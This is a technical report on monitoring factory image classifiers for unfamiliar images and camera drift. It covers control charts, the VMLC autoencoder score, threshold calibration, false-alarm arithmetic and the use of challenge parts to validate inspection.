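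Suppose a classifier has made 40 errors on 2,000 parts, and its error rate then jumps from 2% to 10%. The warning comes after about 80 more parts and the drift state after about 160, so the new model has the 80 or so parts in between to learn from. That may be enough for the small models of 2004, but not for a 50-layer network. In the 2004 experiments, the method lowered a neural network's error on all eight artificial data streams, in one case from 49% to 2%, and it never signalled drift on census data where none was expected.

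The method is hard to use in a factory because it needs the true label of every image, and parts that pass inspection usually never get one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) offers a newer chart that checks whether an image classifier's predicted probabilities still match the actual outcomes. The chart needs no access to the network's internals, but it still needs true labels.

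The warning level is useful even without labels. A plant could start saving full-resolution images when the average distance score is two standard deviations above normal, and act when it reaches three. The engineer who investigates would then have images from when the change began.

### Statistical process control

Factories used statistical process control to set limits and responses long before they had image classifiers. The method, which goes back to Walter Shewhart's work around 1931, distinguishes common causes of variation, which are always present in the process, from assignable causes, which are unusual disruptions that somebody can find and remove.

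*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, uses a school bus to explain the difference between ordinary variation and variation with a specific cause. Patrick Nolan recorded when his bus arrived for about five weeks. The average was 18.9 minutes past eight, with a standard deviation of 2.8 minutes. Control limits three standard deviations either side of the average lie at 10.4 and 27.4 minutes. The bus arrived after the upper limit on two mornings, and Patrick had noted a cause for each. The door opener had broken on one, and there was a new driver on the other. An arrival at 22 minutes past is within the limits and needs no such explanation, because traffic and slow boarding account for it. In a factory, adjusting a machine in response to ordinary variation can make its output worse.

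A plant usually charts the averages of small groups of measurements. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for the cause and record it in an out-of-control action plan. In the chapter's example, a factory making electrical coils traced unusual groups to a new supplier, a wrong die and an overheated oven, but found no cause for one group. Under its plan, staff would respond to the next unusual average by checking the die and then the oven temperature.

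Control limits describe how the process normally behaves, and the chapter warns against drawing specification limits, which describe what the customer needs, on a control chart. The lamp line's specification limit is a percentile of familiar scores, so it also describes normal behaviour. Nobody has shown that an image scoring just above it is unfit for the classifier.

Researchers are still working on control charts for images. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) proposes a framework that classifies camera images, charts the results and diagnoses the fault after a signal. The framework monitors the quality of the production process rather than checking whether the images suit an existing classifier.

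### VMLC step by step

Mascha's Visual Machine Learning Control (VMLC) puts the distance score on a control chart. The software scores familiar images by the autoencoder's redrawing error and takes the usual 97th percentile as the specification limit. It then groups the scores into batches, averages each batch, and sets

$$\text{UCL} = \mu + 3\sigma,$$

where UCL is the upper control limit, $\mu$ is the mean of the batch averages and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. There is no lower limit, because a low distance normally means a familiar image.

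Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and each batch has 50 independent images. The specification limit is then about 6.9. The batch averages have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$, so the upper control limit is about 5.4. For each lamp, VMLC goes through the following steps:

1. The camera photographs the weld and the software computes the distance score.
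2. If the score is above the specification limit, VMLC withholds the classifier's verdict, stores the image in a buffer and asks an expert to label it. Otherwise the verdict stands.
3. The software averages the scores of the latest batch.
4. If the average is above the upper control limit, VMLC calls for a repair, a camera adjustment or retraining.

The two accounts of VMLC differ on what happens to a withheld part. In Mascha's 2023 algorithm, the expert's label replaces the classifier's verdict. In the dissertation, the software marks the part as rejected, and the expert's label is used only for later training. The dissertation's version is more practical on a fast line, where no expert can answer before the next lamp arrives. It also lets the plant keep the rejected lamp for examination.

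In the dissertation, an operator or the software first adjusts the camera settings. If that fails, the operator or a process engineer, who oversees several manufacturing steps, looks for a physical cause such as a broken mount or a changed material. If the change is permanent, the process engineer and an expert on the product decide whether to retrain. Mascha takes this order from lean manufacturing, which requires people to fix an error where it arose. Retraining comes last because it takes expert time and new labels, and may halt production. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* lists similar responses for machine learning in general: investigation, pipeline repairs and retraining.

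### Choosing between repair and retraining

A high batch average looks the same whether the camera has slipped or the supplier has changed the alloy. VMLC's 2023 rule uses the time since the last repair to distinguish these causes. If the average exceeds the limit long after the last repair, the rule calls for another repair. If the average exceeds the limit again within a set number of images after a repair, the rule calls for retraining, on the assumption that a successful repair would have lasted longer. A full buffer also triggers retraining.

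If the camera mount slips, for example, straightening it returns the scores to normal. If a new alloy is shinier, a repair does not lower the scores, so the next batch also exceeds the limit and VMLC recommends retraining.

The rule can fail after a careless repair, which produces the same quick second alarm as a new alloy. The plant might then train the classifier on images from a crooked camera. The rule can also fail if the software uses a moving average. Just after a successful repair, 49 of the last 50 scores still come from before it, so the average is probably still too high and VMLC would immediately signal a need for retraining. The software should therefore clear the old scores after each repair or use separate batches, as Mascha did in his experiments.

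A full buffer alone is poor evidence that the classifier needs retraining, though an expert could still find useful examples in it. VMLC resets the specification limit to the 97th percentile after every retraining, so about 3% of ordinary images will always exceed it. A buffer of 500 would therefore fill after about 17,000 ordinary images even if nothing had changed. This conflicts with Mascha's expectation that the buffer will fill more slowly as the training set grows and unusual images become rarer.

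The dissertation drops both the counter and the full-buffer rule. After each response, someone inspects the system or waits for new scores, and moves to the next response only if the problem persists. This is safer than a fixed count, but a person or a further rule must decide when the problem is over.

### Repairs under artificial drift

To test the drift alarm, Mascha used half of the roughly 14,700 lamp images for training and the other half as simulated production. The software shifted and rotated the production images by an amount that changed at random, and a "repair" reset that amount to zero. The images arrived in 147 batches of 50. The figures below are medians over five training runs, and balanced accuracy again gives good and defective lamps equal weight.

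| When repairs took place | Repairs | Balanced accuracy | Good lamps passed | Defective lamps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.635 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 0.849 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| On a VMLC alarm | 4 | 0.962 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| At fixed intervals | 14 | 0.930 | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| On a classifier-confidence alarm | 14 | 0.962 | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| After every batch | 147 | 0.965 | 99.9% | 93.1% |
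| No drift at all | – | 0.971 | 99.9% | 94.4% |

With four scheduled repairs, 247 of every 1,000 defective lamps would escape detection, compared with 75 if VMLC triggered the four repairs instead. An alarm based on the classifier's confidence did equally well but called for 14 repairs, and Mascha argues that operators would soon lose trust in a system that called them for no apparent reason.

On handwritten digits, the confidence alarm triggered 18 repairs and reached an accuracy of 0.993, while VMLC triggered four and reached 0.982. The comparison is less clear than the table suggests, because each alarm had only one limit. A higher limit for the confidence alarm might have avoided some of the 14 extra repairs with little loss of accuracy.

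Averaged over a run, the remaining disturbance was 0.003 with a repair after every batch, 0.006 with VMLC's four repairs and 0.069 with four scheduled repairs, where 0.1 is a shift of a tenth of the image. This pattern suggests that the drift came in a few sudden jumps, which probably also helped VMLC because they are easier to catch than a slow change. The repairs were also perfect, which Mascha acknowledges is unrealistic, since a real repair may not fully correct the camera or may introduce a new fault.

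### Images from the second camera

Another experiment tested what happens when the images change permanently. Mascha mixed the production images with about 7,500 from the line's second camera. VMLC collected the first 500 images above the specification limit, and the classifier trained on them with their correct labels. Mascha then measured accuracy on the remaining images.

VMLC scored 0.973 for out-of-distribution detection, and classifier confidence scored 0.808. The paper does not define this score, but it is probably the share of selected images that came from the second camera, because picking images at random scored 0.506, almost exactly that camera's share of the mixture. A perfect detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would reach about 0.97 on this mixture, so VMLC did about as well as it could. The score measures how little of the expert's time is spent on familiar images, but does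 not directly measure how many unfamiliar ones get through.

| How images were selected | Balanced accuracy with verdicts withheld | Balanced accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| At random | – | 0.896 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.890 | 0.918 |
| VMLC | 0.938 | 0.926 |

Withholding the verdicts gave the highest accuracy, but only on the images that still received one. About half the lamps would have needed another inspection, which no plant could keep up for long. Retraining restored most of the accuracy, and the classifier still classified every image. Most of the gain came from simply having labelled images from the new camera. Choosing them with VMLC added 3 points over choosing them at random, and less than 1 over choosing them by confidence.

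### Simulated runs

The dissertation also follows the charts over whole runs of 200-image batches. In some runs the disturbance grows by a fixed amount per batch, and in others it changes at random. When nobody responds, the average score rises with the disturbance and accuracy falls. Mascha observes that accuracy can already fall while the average is still well below the specification limit, which lies far above the upper control limit. A monitor with only a single-image limit could therefore miss much of the loss of accuracy. When a repair follows each drift alarm, accuracy recovers.

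He also let the software readjust the simulated camera by searching for the settings with the lowest distance score. This kept the system stable, but the settings it chose were slightly off, so the next batch usually needed another correction. Under the 2023 rule, a second alarm this soon would lead to retraining even though the camera was at fault. In a separate test, the software could try up to 50 settings with 20 images for each, and it restored more than 95% of the original accuracy in only 37% of attempts on the lamp images.

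A real camera would be harder to adjust. Every trial setting takes time, the software may not control the light or the mount, and no setting removes a smear from the lens. Automatic adjustment could also hide a production fault. If the welding laser drifted to one side, the software might shift the image to compensate.

### One strange image in a normal batch

If a lamp with no electrode arrives in a batch with 49 ordinary lamps, its score exceeds the specification limit, so VMLC withholds the verdict and the lamp goes to a person. The batch average hardly changes. With the example limits of 6.9 for one image and 5.4 for a batch of 50, a single image would need a score of about 26 to push an otherwise average batch over the limit. Production can continue, as it should when only one part is bad.

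A completely black frame might score that high and set off both alarms. The plan should then require the operator to look at that image before searching for drift. If the other 49 scores are normal, the likely cause is a missed flash or a dropped frame.

### A slow drift in which no image stands out

Suppose dust gathers on the lens and raises every score by 0.5. The average becomes 5.5, just above the upper control limit, so most batches set off the drift alarm. The share of images above the specification limit rises only from 3% to about 8%, which few people would notice.

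If the scores rise by only 0.2, the control limit takes longer to trigger an alarm, 18 batches on average, because each batch has only about a 6% chance of exceeding it. The drift would be visible on the chart well before then, because nearly every point would lie above the old mean. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* notes that a process may be out of control even when every point is within the limits. A common extra rule raises an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the mean. Here it would need about 10 batches instead of 18, but it would also raise more false alarms. Without any drift, seven points in a row would fall above the mean about once in 250 batches, compared with once in 740 for a point above the control limit. VMLC has no such rule, but a plant could add one without changing the distance score.

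Some changes do not raise the average. Slight blur can reduce an autoencoder's score, so a lower control limit would help detect it. Detecting a frozen camera that keeps sending one ordinary picture requires a different chart. A chart of averages is usually paired with one that plots the range or standard deviation within each group, as *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes. With a frozen camera, the standard deviation would drop to zero.

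### An alarm that stops the line

According to Auburn University's lecture notes, the traditional response to a point outside the limits is to stop the process and look for an assignable cause. If there is none, the alarm was false, and the notes describe false alarms as very expensive and disruptive. A plant that stops for a drift alarm therefore needs a short list of checks and a clear condition for restarting.

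Mascha suggests adjusting the camera with golden samples, which are parts the plant keeps because their normal scores are known. These samples could also help find the cause of an alarm. If a golden sample scores unusually high, the camera or light has probably changed. If it scores normally, the new lamps are probably different, and the process engineer should look at the material and the earlier production steps. Production could restart once a fresh batch has an average score below the limit.

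The response to a drift alarm also has to cover parts already made, because the alarm comes only after a whole batch has passed the camera, and the change may have begun several batches earlier. Mascha's design includes an "invalidate" action, which withdraws verdicts that may be wrong and sets the products aside, but his written algorithm applies it only to single images above the specification limit. For a drift alarm, the plant would have to hold back the affected parts itself, ideally as far back as the last batch that was clearly normal.

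### Stopping, diverting or logging

A plant could combine these ideas into four states. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but each piece comes from a scheme described above.

| State | Condition | What happens to the parts | What happens on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All scores within limits | The classifier decides | Production continues |
| Single-image alarm | One score above the specification limit | A person inspects that part | Production continues |
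| Warning | Batch average two standard deviations high, or seven in a row above the mean | The classifier decides and the software saves the images | An operator checks lens and light at the next break |
| Drift alarm | Batch average above the upper control limit | A person inspects new and recent parts | The plant stops the line or diverts all parts |

The output lost and the labor needed depend on the speed of the line. On a line that makes 600 parts an hour, of which one in a thousand is defective, stopping for an hour loses 600 parts of output but lets no further defects through. Sending every part to manual inspection keeps production going, but at ten seconds a part, an hour's output takes 100 minutes to inspect, so the plant needs two people ready to start. Single-image alarms require much less work. If 3% of ordinary images exceed the specification limit, a person has 18 extra parts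 to inspect each hour, which takes three minutes.

Logging an alarm without acting on it does almost no harm unless the alarm is real. Without repairs, the drift in Mascha's experiment made the classifier reject about 24% of good lamps and pass about 46% of defective ones. At those rates, this line would reject some 140 good parts an hour and let one defective part through every three to four hours instead of every 30 hours. Operators would notice the false rejects long before a customer found a defective part. There would be no false rejects to notice if the fault made the classifier pass everything, as the first lamp model tended to do with blurred and overexposed images.

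Logging still makes sense while a plant is trying out a new monitor, or when it has more alarms than its staff can investigate. In a column on statistical process control charts for the standards body ASTM, Bzik (2024) names high production volume as one reason a plant may get more signals than it can manage. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture adds that there is nothing special about three standard deviations, and that the limits should reflect the costs of a false alarm and a bad part. Each log entry should include the part's serial number or tray, so that staff can find the parts again if the alarm turns out to be real.

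## Setting thresholds, batch sizes and false-alarm rates

Lower thresholds catch more faults but cause more false alarms. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar images, or of drift-free batches, that raise an alarm. The *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar images, or of drifted batches, that raise an alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of parts that pass the camera between the start of a change and the first alarm.

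The *average run length* is the average number of checks up to and including the first alarm, where a check can cover one image or one batch. If every check has the same probability $p$ of an alarm, independently of the others, the average run length is $1/p$. It should be long while the input distribution is unchanged and short after it shifts.

### A day without drift

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, around the clock, and the images have not drifted. The table shows how many false alarms three common settings would cause.

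| Setting | Checks a day | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification limit at the 97th percentile | 10,000 images | 3% | 300 | 33 images |
| Upper control limit at three standard deviations, batches of 50 | 200 batches | 0.135% | 0.27 | 740 batches |
| Two-sample test at the 5% level, batches of 600 | About 17 batches | 5% | 0.8 | 20 batches |

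The specification limit sends the parts in 300 good images to a person for checking, which takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The control limit causes a false alarm about every four days if the batch averages are independent and normally distributed.

Run lengths vary a lot around their average. The control limit gives a 24% chance of a false alarm on the first day, and half of all runs end within 2.6 days. One early alarm is therefore poor evidence that the limit is wrong.

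The 5% level is a convention from research, where people usually run a test once. A plant that wants one false alarm a month from its 500 monthly batches needs a level of 0.2%. This stricter level reduces sensitivity only slightly. For Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on 2,048 features with 5,000 reference images, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.10 to 0.12. A permutation test needs about 500 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

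### Batch size and delay

In the earlier example, familiar scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and dust on the lens raises every score by 0.2. The alarm is delayed by an average of 18 batches of 50, which is about 890 parts, or just over two hours of production. Lowering the limit from three standard deviations to two shortens the delay to 180 parts but raises the number of false alarms from 0.27 to 4.6 a day.

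Changing the batch size has a different effect. If a change raises the scores by $\delta$ standard deviations and the limit lies $L$ standard deviations of the batch average above the mean, a batch of $N$ independent images raises an alarm with probability

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(L - \delta\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The average delay is $N/P$ parts if the change begins with a new batch. With $L = 3$, this gives:

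| Batch size | False alarms a day | Delay, scores up by 0.2 | Delay, scores up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1,120 parts | 18 parts |
| 50 | 0.27 | 890 parts | 50 parts |
| 200 | 0.07 | 460 parts | 200 parts |
| 600 | 0.02 | 620 parts | 600 parts |

Small batches suit large, sudden faults, because the monitor can't raise an alarm until a batch is complete. The press shop's batch size of 600 images would mean waiting almost an hour and a half on this line, even if the light failed completely. Medium-sized batches work better for slight changes.

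The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger batches because they also cause fewer false alarms. If the plant accepts 0.27 false alarms a day with batches of 200, it can lower the limit to 2.55 standard deviations, which cuts the delay in detecting the slight change from 460 parts to 330. A plant could also chart the same scores twice, in batches of 50 and in batches of 200. At the limits in the table, the two charts would together cause at most 0.34 false alarms a day.

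### Few of the single-image alarms are real

Now suppose that 10 of the 10,000 images are truly unfamiliar and that the specification limit detects 90% of them. The monitor flags 9 unfamiliar images and about 300 familiar ones, so only about 3% of the single-image alarms are real:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.03 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.03.$$

An inspector would find nothing unusual about 97% of the diverted parts. *Automated Visual Inspection*, a note on drug manufacturing, warns of a related risk when staff recheck containers that a machine has rejected. They may miss a real defect, and the American regulator could treat the recheck as testing a product until it passes.

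Raising the limit makes a flagged image more likely to be unfamiliar, but the monitor also misses more unfamiliar images. Suppose the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, with the unfamiliar scores centred 3.16 standard deviations higher. With the limit at the 97th percentile of the familiar scores, the monitor would detect 90% of unfamiliar images.

| Specification limit | Familiar images flagged a day | Unfamiliar images detected, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
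|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 500 | 9.4 | 2% |
| 97th percentile | 300 | 9.0 | 3% |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 8.0 | 7% |
| 99.9th percentile | 10 | 5.3 | 35% |

Lowering the limit from the 99th percentile to the 97th catches one more unfamiliar image each day but sends 200 more familiar parts to inspection. This is worthwhile only if missing one such image costs the plant more than paying an inspector for 33 minutes. That could be true of a headlight lamp that might end up in a car, but the 99.9th percentile may be better for a cheap part that somebody checks again later.

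### A limit from ranked scores

These examples use bell curves for simplicity. Real distance scores often have a long upper tail, so a limit calculated from their mean and standard deviation can flag many more images than planned. The p-value of Bates and colleagues avoids this problem. It is a new score's rank from the top among $n$ calibration scores, divided by $n+1$.

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate requires only that the scores be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent images from one unchanged source meet this condition, whatever their distribution. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

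The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, for an image that scores above every calibration image. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.001, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge 999.$$

With only 500 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.1% would never raise an alarm, even for a completely black frame.

The false-alarm rate meets the target only on average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 1,470 images, as on the lamp line, the rate at a 3% target will usually lie between about 2.2% and 3.9%, or 220 to 390 diverted parts a day. With 150 calibration images, the range would be roughly 70 to 570 parts a day.

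A plant that wants more certainty can use a stricter rule from *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, an August 2026 study by Jie Deng of Tongji University. The rule picks the limit so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate stays at or below the target $\alpha$. The number of calibration images that score above the true limit follows a binomial distribution, so the rule looks for the largest $k$ with

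$$P\left(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \ge k\right) \ge 0.95$$

and uses the $k$-th highest calibration score as the limit. For 150 images and a 10% target, $k$ is 9, whereas the p-value rule would use the 15th-highest score.

The extra confidence takes about three times as many images at low targets:

| Target false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Calibration images needed, on average | Calibration images needed, 95% confidence |
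|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 2,995 |

Setting a limit for a 0.1% false-alarm rate takes at least 999 images. If the plant uses exactly 999 and sets the limit at their highest score, there is still a 37% chance that its actual false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1%.

### The rule on images of real products

Deng tested the stricter rule with three detectors on a public collection of production images taken with three imaging methods. For each method, Deng used 300 images of good parts to build the detector's reference, 150 to set the limit and 200 to count false alarms. The target false-alarm rate was 10%, and Deng repeated the test with three different splits of the images.

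The average false-alarm rates for the nine combinations of detector and imaging method were between 4.8% and 6.8%. These rates are well under the target, mostly because of the choice of threshold. A threshold set at the ninth-highest of 150 scores has an expected false-alarm rate of $9/151$, or 6.0%, which is close to the observed rates.

The detection rates varied much more, from 8.9% to 70.7% for point defects, which are very small. With one imaging method, a detector based on DINOv2 reached an average AUROC of 97.4 and found 70.7% of the point defects. Its AUROC changed by only about 0.6 points between splits, but its detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, so a plant that tested a single split could have measured either rate.

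On a second dataset, of magnetic tile images, two detectors had average false-alarm rates of 7.3% and 7.5% and found about 37% of the defects. On one split, the false-alarm rate was 12.3%, above the target. The rule allows this for about 3% of calibration sets, so one such result does not refute it.

The study calibrates defect detectors using only images of good parts, and an alarm is correct if the part is defective. A monitor's calibration images also include known defects, and its alarm is correct if the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the part is good. The study's method for setting the alarm threshold and the numbers of images it requires also apply to monitors, because they depend only on ranking the scores. Its detection rates do not apply, since a detector that misses a tiny pit might still respond strongly to a failing light.

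Deng warns that the guarantee holds only while the images keep coming from the same source, and does not cover later shifts or images correlated within a production batch. Deng recommends considering a new limit after a change to the camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. Deng describes the 10% target as a benchmark or a setting for screening with human review, and advises against using it as a general production setting.

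### Threshold options in MATLAB

The distribution discriminator in MATLAB offers three ways to set a threshold. According to MathWorks, the choice depends on which images the user supplies:

- With familiar images only, the default goal of accepting 95% of them applies. On the example line, this would divert 500 parts a day.
- With unfamiliar images only, it aims to limit the share of them that it wrongly accepts, 5% by default. With the bell curves above, this would divert about 650 parts a day.
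- With both and no stated goal, it maximises balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight. This would divert about 570.

None of these defaults accounts for how rare unfamiliar images are. If 10 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, balanced accuracy penalizes accepting one unfamiliar image as much as rejecting 999 familiar ones. The user can set a different goal, such as accepting 99% of familiar images.

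The names of MATLAB's settings are also easy to misread. MATLAB counts a familiar image as a positive, so its "false positive" is an unfamiliar image that the software accepts, which this report calls a missed detection. MATLAB's true positive goal controls the false-alarm rate. Its scores are also reversed, with low values for unfamiliar images.

Thresholds based on unfamiliar images also depend on which images the engineer chose. If they came from a second camera as different as the lamp line's, almost any threshold would separate them from familiar images, so the software could choose a very loose one that accepts images with subtler changes.

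### Similar parts, repeated tests and different lots

All these calculations assume independent images from an unchanging source, but consecutive parts resemble one another. If any two scores in a batch have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the batch average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single scores. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance for batches of 50 by 3.45. A limit intended to lie three standard deviations above the mean then lies only 1.6 above it, and the 0.27 false alarms a day become about 11.

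Larger batches do not solve this, because the extra images mostly repeat the same information. With the same correlation, about 30% of drift-free batches of 600 images would exceed the limit.

Mascha measures the spread of the batch averages directly instead of dividing by $\sqrt{N}$. This accounts for the correlation between parts if each calibration batch consists of consecutive parts. If the engineer shuffles the images first, the estimate leaves out this correlation, which is still present on the production line.

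Differences between lots cause false alarms in clusters. Suppose one delivery of metal raises the average score by 0.2, but the training set included such deliveries, so the images are familiar. With the original control limit of 5.42, the plant would get about 11 false alarms a day until the delivery ran out. A delivery that lowered the average by 0.2 would cause almost no false alarms, but it would also hide a slight drift.

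If scores typically differ by 0.2 between lots, a limit that allows for this would be about 5.73. A dust film that raises scores by 0.2 would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of lot. A plant that records lot numbers can tell the two apart more easily by comparing each batch with earlier ones from the same lot.

A large calibration set is also less useful if its images come from only a few production lots. A thousand images from ten lots describe the variation between parts well, but they contain only ten examples of how lots differ. Deng recommends calibrating on independent units, which may be whole lots. With thirty lots, the lowest false-alarm rate that calibration could support is about 3% per lot.

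Running more tests produces more false alarms. Five stations that each ran both the control chart and the two-sample test from the example would produce 5.5 false drift alarms a day, although each setting looked reasonable alone. Updating a moving average after every part also adds chances for an alarm. The average of the last 50 scores would exceed the three-sigma limit on about 13 or 14 updates a day. These would come in bursts because consecutive averages share 49 scores, so the software should report each burst as one alarm.

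Repeatedly testing a batch as it grows also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer plans to collect 600 images but tests them after every 100 and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. For a simple test of an average, testing six times raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 15%. The engineer should either wait for the full batch or use a lower p-value threshold for each test.

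### A silent trial run

A plant can measure the actual false-alarm rate by running the monitor without letting it stop the line or divert parts. During this silent trial, the software stores every score with its image, time and lot number. A person then decides which alarms were false.

Engineers quickly notice a badly set specification limit. On the example line, a limit as tight as the one for Mascha's plain autoencoder would flag about 2,400 parts a day instead of 300, a difference they would see within an hour.

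The false-alarm rate for drift takes longer to check. At 0.27 false alarms a day, a month should bring about eight, and 3 to 14 would be consistent with the calculation. Eleven on the first day would suggest correlated images or a difference between lots. An uneventful week with one lot of metal tests very little, so the trial should cover several deliveries, all shifts and at least one routine cleaning of the lens.

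The engineer can use the stored scores to try other settings later. The software can replay a month of scores with batches of 50, 100 and 200 and count the alarms for each. Judging a setting by the same data used to choose it would make it look better than it is, so the engineer should compare settings on the earlier weeks and check the chosen one on the last week.

A silent trial provides much less information about the detection rate. If 10 images in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about one. Mascha reports that the control chart on the real lamp line had triggered no unnecessary actions so far. That is encouraging, but a chart with a limit set far too high would also trigger none.

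### Deliberate faults

To test the drift alarm's limit, the plant has to create some faults itself. An engineer can dim the inspection light in steps, say to 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of its normal strength, and photograph a batch of parts at each step, including defective parts with known labels. The engineer records the distance scores, the alarms and the classifier's errors. If the classifier starts to miss defects at 80% and the drift alarm comes only at 60%, the limit is too high or the score is unsuitable. If the alarm comes at 95% and the classifier still performs well at 80%, the plant may be able to raise the limit.

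The same procedure works for focus, camera angle and exposure time. It should use the actual camera where possible. Darkening or shifting stored images in software is much easier, but Mascha notes that software cannot mimic every visual effect. Physical tests are also incomplete, because a smeared lens is hard to reproduce and a plant cannot make every abnormal part on purpose.

Each kind of fault needs several trials. If the monitor detects the fault in 29 out of 29 independent trials, the plant can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of faults of that kind. Twenty-nine photographs of one part under one dimmed light are not independent trials.

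Deliberate faults also expose software errors that normal operation would hide. In a side experiment by Deng, one of seven training runs finished normally but produced no valid scores, because the software divided by a range of zero. In most programming languages, comparing an invalid number with a limit gives "false", so a monitor with this error would never raise an alarm, and its silent trial would show no false alarms.

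### Challenge parts

A test at installation does not show that the monitor still works months later. Food plants have long dealt with this problem in metal detectors, which also rarely find anything. *Metal Inclusion*, the FDA's guidance for seafood processors, recommends passing test pieces of known detectability through the detector at the start of production, every four hours, whenever relevant conditions change, and at the end. If the plant finds that it has been running without a working detector, it should hold everything made since the last successful check. On a line making 10,000 parts a day, checking every four hours would mean holding up to about 1,700 parts.

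A detector that catches an easy test piece can still miss harder ones. The FDA gives the example of a badly adjusted metal detector that finds a steel sphere 2 mm across but misses a thinner wire up to 24 mm long, depending on how the wire lies. For an image monitor, a slightly blurred image of an ordinary part is a harder and more useful test than a black frame.

Muriki argues in *Trust, but verify* that AI defect detection in food plants needs the same validation as any other critical control point, a step at which a plant controls a safety hazard. Under the European Union's rules for sterile medicines, quoted in the PDA Letter, manufacturers are already expected to test automated inspection equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during a batch.

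How often to check the inspection system is open to interpretation. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* describes the usual practice in drug plants as a check before and after each batch, with extra checks after a repair, restart or suspected fault. These mainly test the camera, light, cables and choice of inspection program. According to the Q&As, more frequent interruptions add little and could mix test pieces with the product. Drug manufacturers can hold a whole batch until the final check, but a lamp line that runs continuously has no natural end point, so a fixed interval, like the four hours for metal detectors, makes more sense there.

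Artificial test pieces can mislead an image classifier. The same Q&A gives the example of imitating freeze-dried medicine, which has shiny crystals, in matt plaster. A neural network may respond to the difference in material instead of the intended defect. A monitor could also raise an alarm simply because the imitation is plaster, and the plant would learn nothing about how the monitor handles real parts.

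For the lamp line, a useful challenge set would contain at least a golden sample, a lamp with a known defect and a lamp unlike any in the training set, such as one without an electrode. The golden sample should pass both the classifier and the monitor. The classifier should reject the lamp with the known defect, but the monitor should not raise a single-image alarm for it. The monitor should flag the lamp without an electrode. Testing the drift alarm takes a whole batch, so an operator could dim the light for 50 parts and then reinspect them.

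Challenge sets contain a much higher proportion of unusual parts than normal production, which can make a monitor look better than it is. *Number of samples in PQ/validation of a fully automated 100% visual inspection* describes test sets for drug inspection with about 20% defects and recommends running them at least ten times. If 20% of the images in a monitor's test set were unfamiliar, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would have 88% real alarms, compared with 3% on the example line. Ten runs would show whether the monitor gives the same answer each time, but they would not test it on new kinds of fault.

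The software should mark challenge images and leave them out of the batch averages. Otherwise, a single image of a lamp without an electrode could raise the next average enough to hide a real fall or trigger a false drift alarm.

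## Unfamiliar images and wrong verdicts

Unfamiliar images matter in a plant mostly because the classifier may get them wrong. If classifiers make more errors on images unlike their training data, and the distance score measures this unlikeness, then an image that sets off an alarm is more likely than other images to have received a wrong verdict.

A classifier can still be unlikely to err on an unfamiliar image. Suppose it errs on 0.1% of familiar images and ten times as often, or 1% of the time, on images that set off an alarm. Then 99 of every 100 alarms concern parts that it judged correctly.

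Both premises also have exceptions. An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the verdict on it right or wrong, so there are four combinations:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An ordinary sound weld passes | A faint weld bead, of a kind in the training set, passes as good |
| **Unfamiliar image** | The light has dimmed slightly, and the classifier still rejects a bent electrode | A weld with two beads passes as good |

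A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise an alarm for everything in the bottom row, but the plant would rather have alarms for the right-hand column, where the verdicts are wrong. The detector would therefore raise an alarm for the dimmed light, even though the verdict is right, and would not raise one for the faint bead, which gets a wrong verdict.

Classifiers regularly make errors on familiar images. At the error rates of Mascha's lamp classifier, a line making 10,000 parts a day, ten of them defective, would have about ten false rejects a day and one escape every two days. A monitor that flags 3% of familiar images, whether or not the verdict is correct, would catch about one of these errors every three days.

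### Unseen defects on steel strip

*Supervising The Supervisor* (2022), by Banf and Steinhagen, two engineers at the German company Fabforce, is the most direct factory-related test of the argument. They trained classifiers on two types of surface defect in hot-rolled steel, then showed them types absent from the training data. The public datasets contained no pictures of defect-free steel, so one defect type stood in for "good" and the other for "defective".

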